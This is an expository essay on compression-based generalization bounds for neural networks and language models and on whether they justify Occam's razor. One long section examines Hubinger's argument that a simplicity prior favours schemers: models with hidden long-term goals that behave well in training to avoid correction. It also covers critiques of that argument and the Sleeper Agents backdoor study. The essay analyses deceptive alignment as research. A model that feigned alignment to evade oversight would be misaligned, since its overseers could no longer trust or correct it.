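This bound limits the model's average loss when the next token after each context in the training text is drawn afresh from the process that produced the text. The contexts themselves stay the same. The bound does not cover contexts that were absent from the training text, so it does not limit the ordinary error on new text.

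This guarantees more when a context allows many continuations. Many words could follow "She opened the door and", so a model that had only memorised the one in its training text would do badly on a newly sampled word. After "To be or not to", the next word is almost always "be", so memorising is enough. Lotfi and colleagues estimated the spread of continuations using another language model, LLaMA2-7B, in place of the true process that generates text, and found high uncertainty in a large number of contexts. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models and found a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. This correlation is weaker support than it sounds, because the comparison covers only four models of increasing size, and almost anything that improves steadily with size would correlate strongly with accuracy.

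With 9 billion data points instead of 8 million, the penalty for a long description is much smaller, so extreme compression no longer gives the best bound. The SubLoRA model gets a token-level bound of 10.49 bits. Low-rank training without the random subspace, now applied to more of the layers, gets 7.85 bits. The best bound, 7.61 bits, is for the GPT-2 that OpenAI had trained in the usual way. The researchers only rounded and coded its weights afterwards, and the resulting model still writes fluent text.

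For comparison with the 7.6-bit bound, the researchers computed the same bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token from a table of what followed the last few tokens elsewhere in the text. The best chain used one previous token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. With four previous tokens, the table became so large that the bound rose to 22.4 bits, while a GPT-2 limited to four tokens of context had a bound of 7.9. The SubLoRA model's bound of 10.49 bits is therefore about the same as the best chain's, while the ordinary GPT-2's is much better.

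The same method works for the LLaMA2 models, which Meta released in 2023. The researchers computed the bounds for publicly available versions with weights rounded to 2 bits, using Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. Random guessing gives a loss of 14.97 bits per token with LLaMA's vocabulary.

| Model | Log-loss bound, 2-bit weights | Log-loss bound, 4-bit weights | Top-1 error bound, 2-bit weights |
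|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 4.49 | 47.55% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 4.96 | 47.85% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 7.33 | 56.24% |

These guarantees cover models that people actually use and are far better than guessing. But they get worse as the models grow, even though larger models predict better. At 2 bits per weight, ten times as many weights make the file ten times as long, and the penalty becomes about three times as large because it grows with the square root of the file's length. The dataset stays the same size, so the smallest model has the best guarantee. GPT-2 shows the same pattern, with bounds of 7.61, 8.50 and 10.47 bits at 124, 355 and 774 million parameters.

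Lotfi and colleagues also tested what a network loses first when it is compressed. They trained one GPT-2 on number sequences generated by short arithmetic programs and another on random sequences of the same numbers. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, accuracy collapsed much sooner on the random sequences. Patterns with a short description thus survived compression better than sequences the network had to memorize, as one would expect if compressed size reflects regularity in the data.

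### Why larger models might have smaller gaps

Developers usually increase the amount of training data as the model grows. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, the best use of a given amount of computing power is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. It bounds the same quantity as the token-level work, the loss on freshly sampled next tokens in the training contexts, but with a sharper inequality.

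Hoeffding's and Azuma's inequalities use only the range of possible losses. If the losses actually vary little, an average settles down faster than the range suggests, and an inequality that measures the variation can take advantage of this. Finzi and colleagues prove one of this kind for martingales that needs nothing beyond the training data. Their bound, in nats per token, is

loss ≤ training loss + C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + quantization gap.

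The complexity C is the length of the description per training token:

C = (N/D)·b·ln 2 + a negligible term,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and b the number of bits per parameter after rounding. The loss-variance term Σ measures how far the losses on actual tokens stray from what the model's own probabilities would lead one to expect. The √(2C) term is the cost of prediction smoothing, and the quantization gap is the extra training loss that comes from rounding the weights.

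The worked example has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so ln V is about 11. With 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, C is about 1/9, and the first term is 11/9, or 1.22 nats. With Σ at about 0.1, the variance term adds 0.03. Smoothing adds 0.47 and rounding about 0.1, for a total of about 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits. Adding this to the training loss of about 2 nats gives an upper bound on the loss of about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for guessing. The older formula multiplies the range by the square root of C/2 instead of by C, so its first term would be about 2.6 nats instead of 1.22.

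A gap of 1.8 nats is still far larger than the true gap. These models see each training token about once, so they have little opportunity to overfit, and Finzi and colleagues say the true gap tends to be extremely small compared with the other components of the loss.

They tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They rounded the weights to 4 bits and dropped the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because the rounding did not work on it. The bound improved steadily with size. The two largest terms stay constant because the ratio of parameters to tokens does, and together they come to about 2 nats at 4 bits per parameter. The reduction in the gap therefore has to come from the variance and the quantization gap, which both shrink as models grow. Their fitted curve for Σ falls from about 0.75 at 70 million parameters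 to 0.31 at 7 billion, which lowers the bound by less than 0.2 nats. The theorem does give smaller gaps for larger models, but the measured effect is a fraction of a nat.

The gap would shrink much faster if larger models also needed fewer bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues estimate how much information a network has absorbed using the regret that Yang and colleagues measured for image networks, which is the number of bits needed to send the data while the network learns minus the number needed with the final network. They compute it as the area between the training curve and its final level. For the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, held only about three times as much information.

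The trend is more persuasive than the absolute numbers. For a model with a billion parameters, the fitted curve gives about 19 billion bits, nearly five times the size of the file with 4-bit weights. The curve would fall below the file size only at 20 to 30 billion parameters, well beyond the largest model in the study. The subtraction is not rigorous either. If the text can be described, given the network, in fewer bits than the network's own code uses, the method subtracts too much and understates the information in the network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction and treats the result as a crude estimate.

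*Requential Coding* (2026) replaces the heuristic with a rigorous code, which describes student networks that learn from another network's output. With the training data fixed at 2 billion tokens, both its bounds and the actual test loss improve as the models grow. The bounds are also better than rounding the weights to 4 bits could achieve, even if rounding didn't worsen the models' performance. This supports the claim that large networks can have relatively short descriptions better than the earlier GPT-2 results did.

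Finzi and colleagues point out that their estimate shows the complexity is low but doesn't explain why. The training curve could have had a different shape. The estimate also bounds only how much information the network took in from the text. It doesn't compare that network with others that would have fitted the text equally well, which is the comparison the selection claim is about.

### Judges that need only a few bits

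Most changes made to a model after pretraining are small, and as in transfer learning with image networks, the description has to cover only the change. Lotfi and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 on two classification tasks. On one of them, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, SubLoRA training from the pretrained model gave an error bound of 35.3 per cent. The same procedure from random weights gave a bound of 71.7 per cent, which is worse than guessing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers a later stage of training, in which models practise on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

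*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives the shortest descriptions so far. A judge here is a language model that reads a prompt, usually with another model's response, and decides whether it is safe. Companies publish such models, and a user may want to adapt one to new rules with only a few hundred labelled examples. Lamb and colleagues freeze the published model and train a tiny adaptor, and only the adaptor counts towards the description.

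Their most compact adaptor, LoRA-GT, learns between one and four numbers for each layer of the network. Fixed matrices, which the decoder can rebuild from the frozen weights and a random seed, turn these numbers into corrections to all the layer's weight matrices. Llama Guard 3 8B, a judge with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers. With one number per layer and 2 bits per number, the adaptation consists of 32 values, each −1, 0 or 1, and one common scale. The values take 64 bits and the scale takes 16, which makes 80 bits, plus a few for the seed and the choice of settings. Earlier versions of the method stored a separate scale for each layer and needed 576 bits.

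The researchers adapted five judge models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to four safety benchmarks. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the five, each at 95 per cent confidence.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Certified error | Error on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% |
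| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% |

On BeaverTails, the bound was within two percentage points of the measured error for every model, much tighter than any pretraining bound. Ordinary LoRA adaptors, which took between 0.8 and 28 million bits to describe on BeaverTails, had slightly lower test errors but vacuous bounds on every benchmark. How tight the bound was depended much more on the size of the adaptor than on the size of the judge.

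Lamb and colleagues found that a held-out test gave a tighter guarantee than the compression bound when they set aside about 10 per cent of the examples on the two smallest benchmarks, or 1 per cent on Aegis. The compression bound has the advantage that every example can be used for both training and certification, but it applies only while the prompts and the model that answers them stay the same.

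### How short the descriptions are

The next table compares the files used for these bounds, with the best image classifier for CIFAR-10 for reference. The file sizes for GPT-2, LLaMA2 and Pythia are estimates based on the number of stored values and the bits per value.

| Network | What the file describes | Compressed size | Data points | Bits per data point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | change from random weights | 1.2 KB | 50,000 images | 0.2 |
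| GPT-2 small, SubLoRA | change from random weights | 2–102 KB | 8 million documents | 0.002–0.1 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | all weights | 3.5 GB | 140 billion tokens | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | all weights | 1.8 GB | 1.2 trillion tokens | 0.01 |
| LLaMA2-70B | all weights | 18 GB | 1.2 trillion tokens | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B on Egida | change from a trained judge | 10 bytes | 792 examples | 0.1 |

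The largest file is more than a billion times the size of the smallest, yet none takes much more than 0.2 bits per data point. The bounds require a description that is short compared with the data, so even a very long description qualifies if there is enough text. LLaMA2-70B, for example, compresses to about 140 billion bits, which is simple only compared with 1.2 trillion tokens.

For language models, whether the evidence supports the compressibility claim depends on how short a description the claim requires. The GPT-2 model compressed to kilobytes uses less than 0.01 bits per parameter and can't write a sentence. The LLaMA2 models write well but use about 2 bits per parameter. A fluent model might have a much shorter description, but these methods have not produced one.

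Lamb and colleagues explain that their guarantee for the 80-bit judge measures the complexity of the adaptation relative to the frozen model, not the complexity of the resulting judge. The judge is therefore not a counterexample. Writing down the entire judge at 2 bits per weight would take about 16 billion bits. The small file is good evidence that a capable model needs very little new information to apply a new set of safety rules, but it is no evidence that pretraining produced a simple model, because the prior takes the pretrained model as given.

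## The argument from good generalization to a simplicity prior that favours schemers

Compression bounds derive good generalization from a short description. Evan Hubinger, the AI safety researcher behind the detailed simplicity argument for scheming, reasons in the opposite direction, from networks' good generalization to the conclusion that training must act like a simplicity prior. He argues that under such a prior, a schemer may be the most likely outcome. In February 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized arguments of this kind, and Hubinger answered them in a long public exchange.

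### Why larger networks might be simpler

Hubinger's early evidence was double descent, which Mikhail Belkin and colleagues discovered. As a network grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises as it starts to overfit. The error peaks when the network is about large enough to just fit all its training data, then falls again as the network grows further. *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (Hubinger, 2019) explains the peak by the number of available solutions. At the peak, perhaps only one realistic solution fits the data, so SGD returns it however badly it generalizes. A larger network has many solutions with no training error, and the inductive bias of training determines which one SGD finds. Any further improvement on new data must come from that bias.

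Hubinger's follow-up post, *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), adds Occam's razor to the argument. If two models fit the data equally well and one generalizes better, the razor implies the better one is simpler. Larger networks would then be simpler than smaller ones that fit the same data, despite having more parameters. Hubinger does not think this holds for literal Kolmogorov complexity, because trained weights contain a lot of noise that takes many bits to write down. The claim is about an "essential complexity" that leaves the noise out.

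In the 2024 exchange, Hubinger argued more generally that anyone who really believes Occam's razor should think a learning algorithm generalizes exactly to the extent that it approximates a simplicity prior. On this view, neural networks must approximate such a prior because they generalize, and larger networks must approximate it more closely because they generalize better. Hubinger also suggested that this happens because larger networks can run algorithms that need more computation, so training can find the simplest solution within a wider range of algorithms.

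The 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* offers two other kinds of evidence. One is grokking, in which a network trained on an arithmetic task performs badly on new problems for a long time and then settles on exactly the right algorithm. The other is work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found that SGD arrives at particular solutions about as often as drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the training data. Hubinger takes both as signs that the outcome depends little on the path training takes, but leans only slightly towards this view. In case the path does matter, the talk has a separate argument for scheming that does not use a simplicity prior.

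Double descent is shakier evidence than the posts suggest. In a comment summarising the main follow-up study, Rohin Shah noted that most of its results appear only when some of the training labels, usually 10 to 20 per cent, are random. Another commenter said that the effect disappears if developers stop training once the error on held-out data stops improving. But Hubinger's argument doesn't depend on double descent, because it relies only on the fact that larger networks usually generalize better.

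The step from good generalization to short descriptions is harder to repair. A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* pointed out that people who call a function simple may mean either that it is smooth or that it has a short description. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth, and rounding a network's weights shortens its description without making it smoother. A preference for smooth functions might therefore account for much of the good generalization we see.

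### Why a simplicity prior might favour schemers

In the talk, Hubinger assumes training tasks so varied and demanding that any model that does well on them fully understands what its developers want. He considers three kinds of model that would do well on them. An internally aligned model has the developers' goal written into it. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to the place in its own knowledge where it represents what they want, and pursues whatever it finds there. A deceptively aligned model, which is a schemer, has an unrelated long-term goal and works out that it should behave well for now.

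Hubinger treats each model as a world model, a search procedure and an objective, although a real network may have no separate part that holds its goal. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge and planning ability, so their descriptions differ in length only because of the objective. The internally aligned model's objective has to specify everything the developers want. The corrigibly aligned model needs a pointer precise enough to pick out the right thing in every training situation. The schemer needs only the simplest goal that extends into the long term, such as collecting gold coins, and it works out everything else as it runs, using knowledge that all three models have.

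Hubinger regards deception as a simple strategy that fits a lot of data, because one short goal, combined with knowledge the model needs anyway, produces the right behaviour on every training task. If the developers' goal becomes more complicated, the aligned objectives get longer but the schemer's does not.

The schemer's extra reasoning takes time, so a preference for fast algorithms would count against scheming. Hubinger doubts that this will help much. The argument uses network size as a rough measure of computation, and the smallest network able to fit its training data sits near the peak of the double descent curve, where generalization is worst. Hubinger concludes that regularities in the real world tend to have short programs rather than fast ones, and that developers seeking better generalization will move towards simplicity. Carlsmith instead thinks the schemer's extra reasoning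 matters more than its simpler goal.

The talk doesn't estimate how strong the preference for schemers would be. Hubinger says developers might overcome a 10-bit preference (a factor of about a thousand) with a fairly modest change to training, but may have to redesign training fundamentally to overcome a 10,000-bit one.

### The overfitting parody

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) mainly targets Carlsmith's worry that so many goals would motivate scheming, while performing well without scheming takes a fairly specific goal. On this argument, there are "more" schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one.

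They reply with a parody. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do anything on inputs it has not seen. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so we should expect training to produce one. This argument has the same form as the one it parodies, but its conclusion is false.

Their example is a network that Ethan Caballero and colleagues trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions from problems to answers is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. Counting only the functions that give the correct answers to the 992 training problems shortens that number by only about 4,000 digits. Almost none of these functions get half of the other problems right, yet the trained network generalized to new ones.

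Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks during training for mistakes on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks classified nearly all their training data correctly but did no better than chance on test data, while ordinary training in the same setting reached 98.5 per cent test accuracy. Many of the networks that generalized badly had weights close to those that ordinary training finds.

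Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, if the only two possibilities are that an event happens or doesn't, every event has a probability of one half. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

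They also parody the simplicity argument by reasoning that an overfitted network could do something trivial outside its training set, such as always giving the same answer, so overfitting should be simpler than generalizing. This version is less convincing. Carlsmith replied that it does not seem simple to fit the training data and then switch to a completely different function everywhere else. Such a network would have to store the training answers, which takes a lot of bits.

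Carlsmith also objected more broadly that the fact that networks don't overfit counts against schemers only if training favours some property that schemers lack. The obvious candidate is simplicity, so the argument again depends on whether schemers are simple.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger agrees that the parody fails, but says it fails because it counts functions when it should count the programs that compute them. In the coin-flip picture of the Solomonoff prior, a short program uses only the beginning of a very long tape of flips, and the rest of the tape has no effect. All the tapes that begin with that program therefore behave identically, and they all add to its probability.

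Suppose the rule for addition takes 10 bits, while a program that memorises the training problems takes 20 bits, plus 5 that determine its answers to new problems. If we count functions, there are 32 ways to overfit and one way to generalize. But if we count programs on a 25-bit tape, the rule leaves 15 bits free, so 32,768 tapes compute it and only 32 memorise. This makes the rule about a thousand times more likely than memorisation, so we should expect networks to generalize, as they do.

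Hubinger then applies the same method to scheming. Every candidate model has n bits of world model and m bits of search procedure, so these cancel out of the comparison. The aligned objective takes a bits. A particular deceptive objective takes l + b bits, where l is the minimum needed to have any long-term goal and b specifies which one. Hubinger assumes for the sake of argument that a is smaller than l + b, so the aligned objective is simpler than any single deceptive one. Deception is still more likely if l is smaller than a, because the model behaves equally well in training whatever value the b bits take.

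The table works this out for a = 12, l = 8 and b = 7.

| Objective | Bits each | Number of objectives | Probability of each | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 12 | 1 | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 4,096 |
| Deceptive | 15 | 128 | 1 in 32,768 | 1 in 256 |

Each schemer is one-eighth as likely as the aligned model, but together the schemers are 16 times as likely. In general, the schemers together are 2^(a − l) times as likely as the aligned model, regardless of b. Hubinger thinks the real situation is probably worse, with even the simplest deceptive objective shorter than the aligned one.

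Hubinger draws the opposite conclusion to the parody's. For Hubinger, the fact that networks do not overfit is "the entire reason why deceptive alignment is likely", since a preference for compact solutions would favour a compact strategy like deception. Hubinger would worry much less about deception if networks tended to memorise, though such networks would also be less capable.

The result depends heavily on which objectives are counted. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the model includes only one objective that performs well without being deceptive. There might be many others, such as goals that closely track the reward in training without being exactly what the developers intended. With 16 of them at 12 bits each, the two groups in the table would be equally likely. Hubinger accepted the point and said that the model was meant to be the simplest possible. The result depends just as much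 on the assumption that every value of the b bits gives a workable goal. If only four of the 128 deceptive objectives led to good behaviour in training, the schemers together would be half as likely as the aligned model.

### Whether training resembles a simplicity prior

Belrose replied that deep learning does not approximate Solomonoff induction "in any meaningful sense". Solomonoff induction weighs programs of every length and running time, while training adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed. Belrose granted that a true Solomonoff prior might well lead to scheming, but took this as a reason not to model real training that way. The two sides therefore fairly closely agree on what would follow from such a prior, but disagree about the selection claim.

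Hubinger conceded that the biases of real networks are certainly not pure simplicity, and that Kolmogorov complexity is badly wrong about some aspects of them. Hubinger still called it a reasonable first approximation, given that networks generally do not overfit, and said one could adapt the argument to programs of a fixed size. Ideally one would count settings of a network's actual weights, but Hubinger thinks nobody understands them well enough to do this effectively. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, agreed with that assessment.

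The argument also depends on which programming language is used to measure simplicity. Hubinger would choose the one whose prior comes closest to how networks generalize. But Belrose and Pope had already objected that if the language is defined as the one in which likely hypotheses have short descriptions, "simple" is just another word for "likely". Our intuition that gold coins are a simpler goal than human welfare is then weak evidence about which goal training would produce. Nobody has written down the language that matches neural networks, so nobody can check whether l is smaller than a in it.

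Belrose and Pope argue that the known biases of networks are evidence against scheming. Modern deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve. Networks also favour low-frequency functions, whose output changes little when the input changes a little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could get away with scheming.

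Neither point is strong evidence about current systems. One commenter replied that the limit on reasoning applies to a single pass through the network, while language models can reason over many passes by writing out their steps. The commenter also noted that these models already change their behaviour dramatically when the prompt changes. Belrose answered that training shapes every pass to imitate the training data, so chaining passes adds no tendency to scheme. That may be right, but it is a different argument from the one about shallow networks.

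More recent evidence counts against Hubinger's general principle. Teney (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, studied activation functions, the simple operations that a network applies at each of its units. The usual choice, ReLU, gives networks a bias towards simple functions, which was nearly ideal for classifying images. On several other tasks, including tables of data and the arithmetic problems used to study grokking, Teney got better results with activation functions that favour more complex functions. So a stronger simplicity bias doesn't always improve generalization. The arithmetic result is a particular problem for Hubinger, who cites grokking as evidence for a simplicity prior. Rules of arithmetic have very short programs, so a network that favoured short programs should have learned these tasks easily. ReLU networks seem more likely to favour some other kind of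 simplicity.

Turner objected to using formal notation at all. In Turner's view, the symbols only restate the informal intuitions that a network divides into a world model, a search procedure and an objective, that description length affects what training produces, and that goals which seem simple to us are simple in the relevant sense. Turner argued that the notation adds no evidence for these intuitions and makes the argument harder to criticise. Hubinger answered that the formalism was meant to prevent mistakes in reasoning, and compared it to a proof checker, which confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that the assumptions are true.

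On that description, the bit model shows that someone can consistently expect networks both to generalize and to scheme, which the parody had seemed to rule out. But it gives no reason to believe that l is smaller than a. The case for that still rests on the talk's informal comparison of goals.

Hubinger said that experiments were a better guide than theory, and cited the *Sleeper Agents* study, in which researchers trained models to behave badly when a particular trigger appeared. Later safety training removed the behaviour from small models but not from large ones. Hubinger took this as strong evidence that training does not remove deceptive reasoning by default. Turner thought it very weak evidence, because the researchers had trained the deception in directly, and training might act differently on deception that arose from a model's own goals. The study also tests whether deception persists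 once it exists, while the simplicity argument is about whether it arises.

### Where the bounds would come in

Hubinger's case for scheming uses a simplicity prior inferred from the fact that networks generalize. The talk and the two 2019 posts do not rely on compression bounds, and nobody in the 2024 exchange cites one, although non-vacuous bounds for neural networks had existed since 2017.

Compression-based bounds would still be a natural way to make the premise quantitative, because they replace an inferred simplicity with a measured compressed size. Wilson doesn't discuss scheming, but comes close to this version of the argument in claiming that PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds rigorously characterise double descent and the success of very large networks, the phenomena Hubinger began with. Lotfi and colleagues, who also don't discuss scheming, describe their finding that large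 models compress much further than previously known as an expression of Occam's razor.

However, the bounds don't justify Hubinger's inference. They imply that a network which fits its training data and has a short description will probably do well on new data, but not that a network which does well on new data must have a short description. A network that takes billions of bits to write down can still do well on a held-out test, and its score there is good evidence that it generalizes.

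## Whether the bounds give any reason to prefer short hypotheses

Compression bounds show that a hypothesis with a short description is likely to predict well if it fits the training data, and since the 1980s researchers have read such results as a mathematical defence of Occam's razor. But the proof works for any prior chosen before seeing the data, including one that gives most of its weight to very long hypotheses. If such a prior can produce an equally tight bound, a tight bound gives no reason to prefer short hypotheses, let alone to think that training favours them.

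### The original Occam theorem

In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined what it means to learn a class of rules efficiently. Given examples labelled by an unknown rule from the class, the learner must quickly return a rule that, with high probability, is wrong on only a small share of new examples. Theorists call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In *Occam's Razor*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) proved that a class is learnable in this sense whenever an efficient method can find a nearly shortest rule that fits the examples. They required only a nearly shortest rule because for some classes nobody knows an efficient way to find the shortest one.

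They called such a method an Occam algorithm. If the true rule takes ℓ bits to describe, then after m examples the algorithm must return a rule of at most ℓ^c × m^α bits, where c is at least 1 and α is less than 1, so the limit grows more slowly than the number of examples. With ℓ = 20, c = 1 and α = 1/2, the limit is 2,000 bits for 10,000 examples and 20,000 bits for a million.

The proof uses the same counting argument as the bound for hypotheses with no training error. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, first prove a version of the theorem in terms of N, the number of rules the algorithm could return. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule has an error of at most ε if

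m ≥ (ln N + ln 1/δ)/ε,

up to a constant factor. They then derive the version about length by observing that there are only about 2^L rules of up to L bits. For 10,000 examples, a limit of 2,000 bits and δ = 0.05, the error is at most about 14 per cent. Length enters the proof only in this last step, as a way of limiting N.

### Long rules that are just as scarce

Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, argues that the scarcity of short rules does all the work and their shortness does none. Shalizi's example begins by numbering all possible rules in order, so that long rules have large serial numbers. Given n examples, the learner may use only rules whose serial number is

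m^(m^m), where m is a prime number no greater than n.

For n = 10,000 there are 1,229 such primes, and so 1,229 rules. The serial number for m = 5 takes about 7,000 bits, and the one for m = 7 takes about 2.3 million. The one for m = 11 takes nearly a trillion, and most of the rest are too long for any physical object to store. Yet if one of these rules classifies all 10,000 examples correctly, its true error is at most about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because 1,229 × (1 − q)^10,000 falls below 0.05 once q exceeds about 0.001. This guarantee is much better than the 14 per cent for rules of up to 2,000 bits because there are far fewer candidates. Shalizi adds that a random selection of just as few rules would work too.

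Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, turned this kind of objection into a rival theorem. For inputs of a fixed length, there are finitely many yes-or-no rules. There are eight possible three-bit inputs, for example, and therefore 256 rules. An Occam algorithm searches the C simplest rules, while Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" algorithm searches the C most complex. The proof depends only on how many rules are searched, so both algorithms need the same number of examples. If the original theorem justified preferring simple rules, Herrmann's would justify preferring complex ones.

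Herrmann concludes that neither theorem supports preferring short hypotheses. The set of candidates has to be small and contain a rule close to the true one. The learner doesn't know the true rule, so Herrmann thinks the theorem relies mostly on an unstated assumption that the available rules are similar enough for a small selection to include a good approximation.

Leuenberger (2024), in *Occam's razor justification, missing page number*, put Herrmann's argument to Ming Li, a co-author of a textbook on Kolmogorov complexity. Li replied that if a learner favours only a few "complex" hypotheses, those hypotheses must have low Kolmogorov complexity because there are so few of them. Shalizi's primes fit this reply well, since any rule in the set can be identified by a short formula and a prime below 10,000, which takes at most 14 bits to write.

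The reply fails if the programs are selected at random. Suppose somebody draws 1,024 random programs of a million bits each and gives the list to the sender and receiver before the data arrive. Ten bits then identify any program on the list, but without the list almost all of them take about a million bits to describe. The bound counts only those ten bits. Short hypotheses still have better guarantees, but "short" now means "near the front of a list agreed on in advance", and any hypothesis could be there.

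The bounds for neural networks already use lists of this kind. In subspace training, the sender and receiver share the random starting weights, and the file contains only the change from those weights. If the starting weights came from physical coin flips instead of a short seed, the bound would be the same, even though nearly every network on the list would have a Kolmogorov complexity of millions of bits.

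### Whether Anti-Occam algorithms make sense

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, argue that Herrmann's algorithm is not well defined. One can always lengthen a rule's description, for instance by adding redundant steps, so there may be no longest description to start from. Allowing only the shortest description of each rule would solve this problem, but for some classes finding that description is intractable.

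They also reject the similarity assumption. An Occam algorithm's length limit is at least as long as the true rule, so the true rule is always among the candidates. A learner that doesn't know this length can start with the shortest rules and raise the limit until one fits. An Anti-Occam algorithm has no such starting point, so it would have to accept every rule above some minimum length to be sure of including the true one. There are 2^(2^n) rules for n-bit inputs, and nearly all of them are long, so the algorithm would need about seven times as many examples as there are possible inputs to guarantee an error of at most 10 per cent.

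In a later addition to the 2010 note, Shalizi sympathises with much of this reply but thinks anti-Occam algorithms are well defined. They depend on how one writes the rules down, but so do Occam algorithms. Keinath-Esmail and Louis grant that the construction is possible if the inputs have a fixed length and each rule has a single description. Their stronger point is that a learner with no other knowledge can easily ensure that a length-ordered search includes the true rule.

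Keinath-Esmail and Louis claim only this practical advantage. They agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think a simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true. In principle, any other discrete quantity with a lowest value could replace length. They also doubt that Blumer and colleagues meant to defend a philosophical principle. Their reason is that a 1992 paper co-written by Manfred Warmuth, one of Blumer's co-authors, describes Occam algorithms as using a "small" class of hypotheses and doesn't mention simplicity. Judea Pearl, whose work Blumer and colleagues built on, had written in 1978 that simplicity was incidental to the analysis.

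Another argument for short hypotheses, from the LessWrong forum post *what is an anti occamian prior*, relies on probabilities adding up to one rather than on learning theory. If a hypothesis has a probability of 0.01 per cent, at most 9,999 others can be equally probable, so every hypothesis beyond some length must be less probable than this one. That is correct, but it restricts only the probabilities of sufficiently long hypotheses. A prior could still give nearly all its weight to hypotheses between one million and two million bits long. A network of fixed size has finitely many weight settings, so even this restriction need not apply to networks.

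Herrmann also complained that the theorem runs in the less interesting direction, and that it would be more significant if every learnable class had an Occam algorithm. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt had proved this in 1990 for the many classes in which adding a list of exceptions to any rule gives another rule in the class. Their result let the length of the returned rule depend on the confidence demanded. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed this limitation.

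This converse does not justify Hubinger's inference from good generalization to a simplicity prior. It shows only that somebody could build a learner that returns short rules for the class, and the learner that originally generalized may work differently.

### Short in which language

A deeper problem, according to *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024), is that description length depends on the language used, so it is not an objective property of a single hypothesis.

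Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept this but don't regard it as a defect, because how easy a rule is to learn also depends on how it is written. In their example from logic, a rule consists of three lists of conditions and answers "yes" if all the conditions on at least one list hold. Finding a rule of this form that fits the data can be as hard as colouring a graph with three colours, which has no known efficient method. But any such rule can be rewritten as a series of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold, and an efficient algorithm can find a rule in this form. If each list has ten conditions, the original rule mentions 30 conditions, while the version that is easier to find mentions up to 3,000.

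Any code fixed in advance gives a valid bound, so researchers who only want a guarantee need not worry about which one they use. The choice matters for the selection claim, that training follows a particular ranking of networks, because the ranking can change with the code. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Lotfi and colleagues trained in a subspace took 1.2 kilobytes, while the one they compressed by deleting weights took 57.8 kilobytes. Anyone who says that training favours short descriptions has to say which code they are using to measure length, or show that the choice doesn't matter.

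### Simplicity as a good bet

Sterkenburg nevertheless defends a form of Occam's razor, for classes of hypotheses instead of single ones. The measure of simplicity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a precise version of capacity. It is the largest number of data points that the class can label in every possible way, and it doesn't depend on how the hypotheses are written down. It can differ greatly from length. For example, a class of sine waves that differ only in frequency has infinite VC dimension, even though each wave has just one adjustable number, because there are arbitrarily large sets of points that the waves can label in every possible way.

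Sterkenburg gives a means-ends argument for choosing a simple class of hypotheses. Guarantees that hold for every data distribution become stronger as the class's capacity falls, so anyone who wants such a guarantee has a reason to choose a simple class. But the guarantee is only that the learner will probably find a hypothesis nearly as good as the best in the class, and even the best may be bad. Pedro Domingos made this objection in 1999, and Sterkenburg accepts it. The justification is relative to the chosen class, and researchers have to choose that class based on what they already know.

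Modern networks form classes too rich for this advice to be of much use. Sterkenburg's 2026 sequel on regularization therefore considers a large class that the researcher divides into a sequence of smaller ones, giving each a weight w. The penalty for a hypothesis is then proportional to

sqrt((VC dimension of its class − ln w − ln δ)/m).

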